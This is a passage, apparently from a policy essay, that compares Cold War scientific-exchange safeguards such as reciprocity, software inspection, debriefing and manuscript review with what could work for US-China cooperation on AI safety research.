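| Reciprocity | Test results or incident summaries that both sides send at the same time | The officials who run the alert channel |
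| Inspection of a duplicate set of equipment | Inspection of shared testing software before anyone runs it | Each government's own testing body |
| Debriefing | Voluntary notes on what the other side asked about | The participants' employers |

The central office would be the most useful addition, as it probably was in 1962, but also the hardest to set up. Companies would have to tell the government about conversations they might prefer to keep private, and some would fear that competitors could learn of them. The office could ask for perhaps only the subject, the date and the visiting organisation. It would need to tell companies when it saw a pattern, or they would soon stop reporting.

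Inspection may work better for software than it did for cables. Both sides can compute a short digital fingerprint to confirm that the copy they run is identical to the one the host inspected, instead of relying on a duplicate set. This rules out a last-minute substitution but does not reveal a backdoor that the inspectors missed, so each side should run shared tests on computers that hold nothing valuable and have no outside connection.

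Debriefing has the same drawback it had when Patrick Wall turned away the CIA's representative. If Chinese participants think every friendly question will end up in an intelligence file, they will say less about their own accidents. Employers could limit the notes to unusual requests and tell participants on both sides that employers keep such notes.

Other safeguards do not transfer well. Limits on how far a visitor could drive from his university made some sense when he might photograph a factory, but they do not stop a researcher from sending an idea home by message. The Corson panel allowed restrictions on who could participate in a particular project, and these are still possible where the government pays for university research. For a company's own research, managers would have to decide whether to restrict participation.

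The panel's 60-day review of manuscripts would also be slow for AI, where a result can be out of date in a few months. Companies already decide what their staff may publish, so they could take only days to check safety papers for methods that a rival could use immediately.

AI safety research would be harder for the government to review than cryptography was. The National Security Agency had its own experts to review cryptography papers, but a reviewer of AI safety research would need to know which unpublished methods American and Chinese laboratories already have, and most people with that knowledge work for the laboratories.
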